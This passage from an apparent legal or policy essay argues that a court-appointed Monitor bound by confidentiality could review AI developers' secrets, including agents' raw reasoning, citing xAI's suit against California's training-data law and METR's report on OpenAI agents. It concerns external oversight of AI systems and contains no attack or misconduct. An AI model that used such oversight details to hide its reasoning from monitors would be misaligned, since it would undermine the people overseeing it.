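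Developers will also object that the order would expose their trade secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That objection is much weaker against an order that shows the secrets only to a Monitor bound by confidentiality.

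METR's report suggests that the public summary can be informative too. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of its agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and still published a detailed account. But OpenAI decided what to withhold. Under a court order, the Company should have to identify each secret and explain how publishing it would cause harm, and the judge should settle any dispute after reading the passage in private. Until the judge rules, the Monitor could publish everything else.
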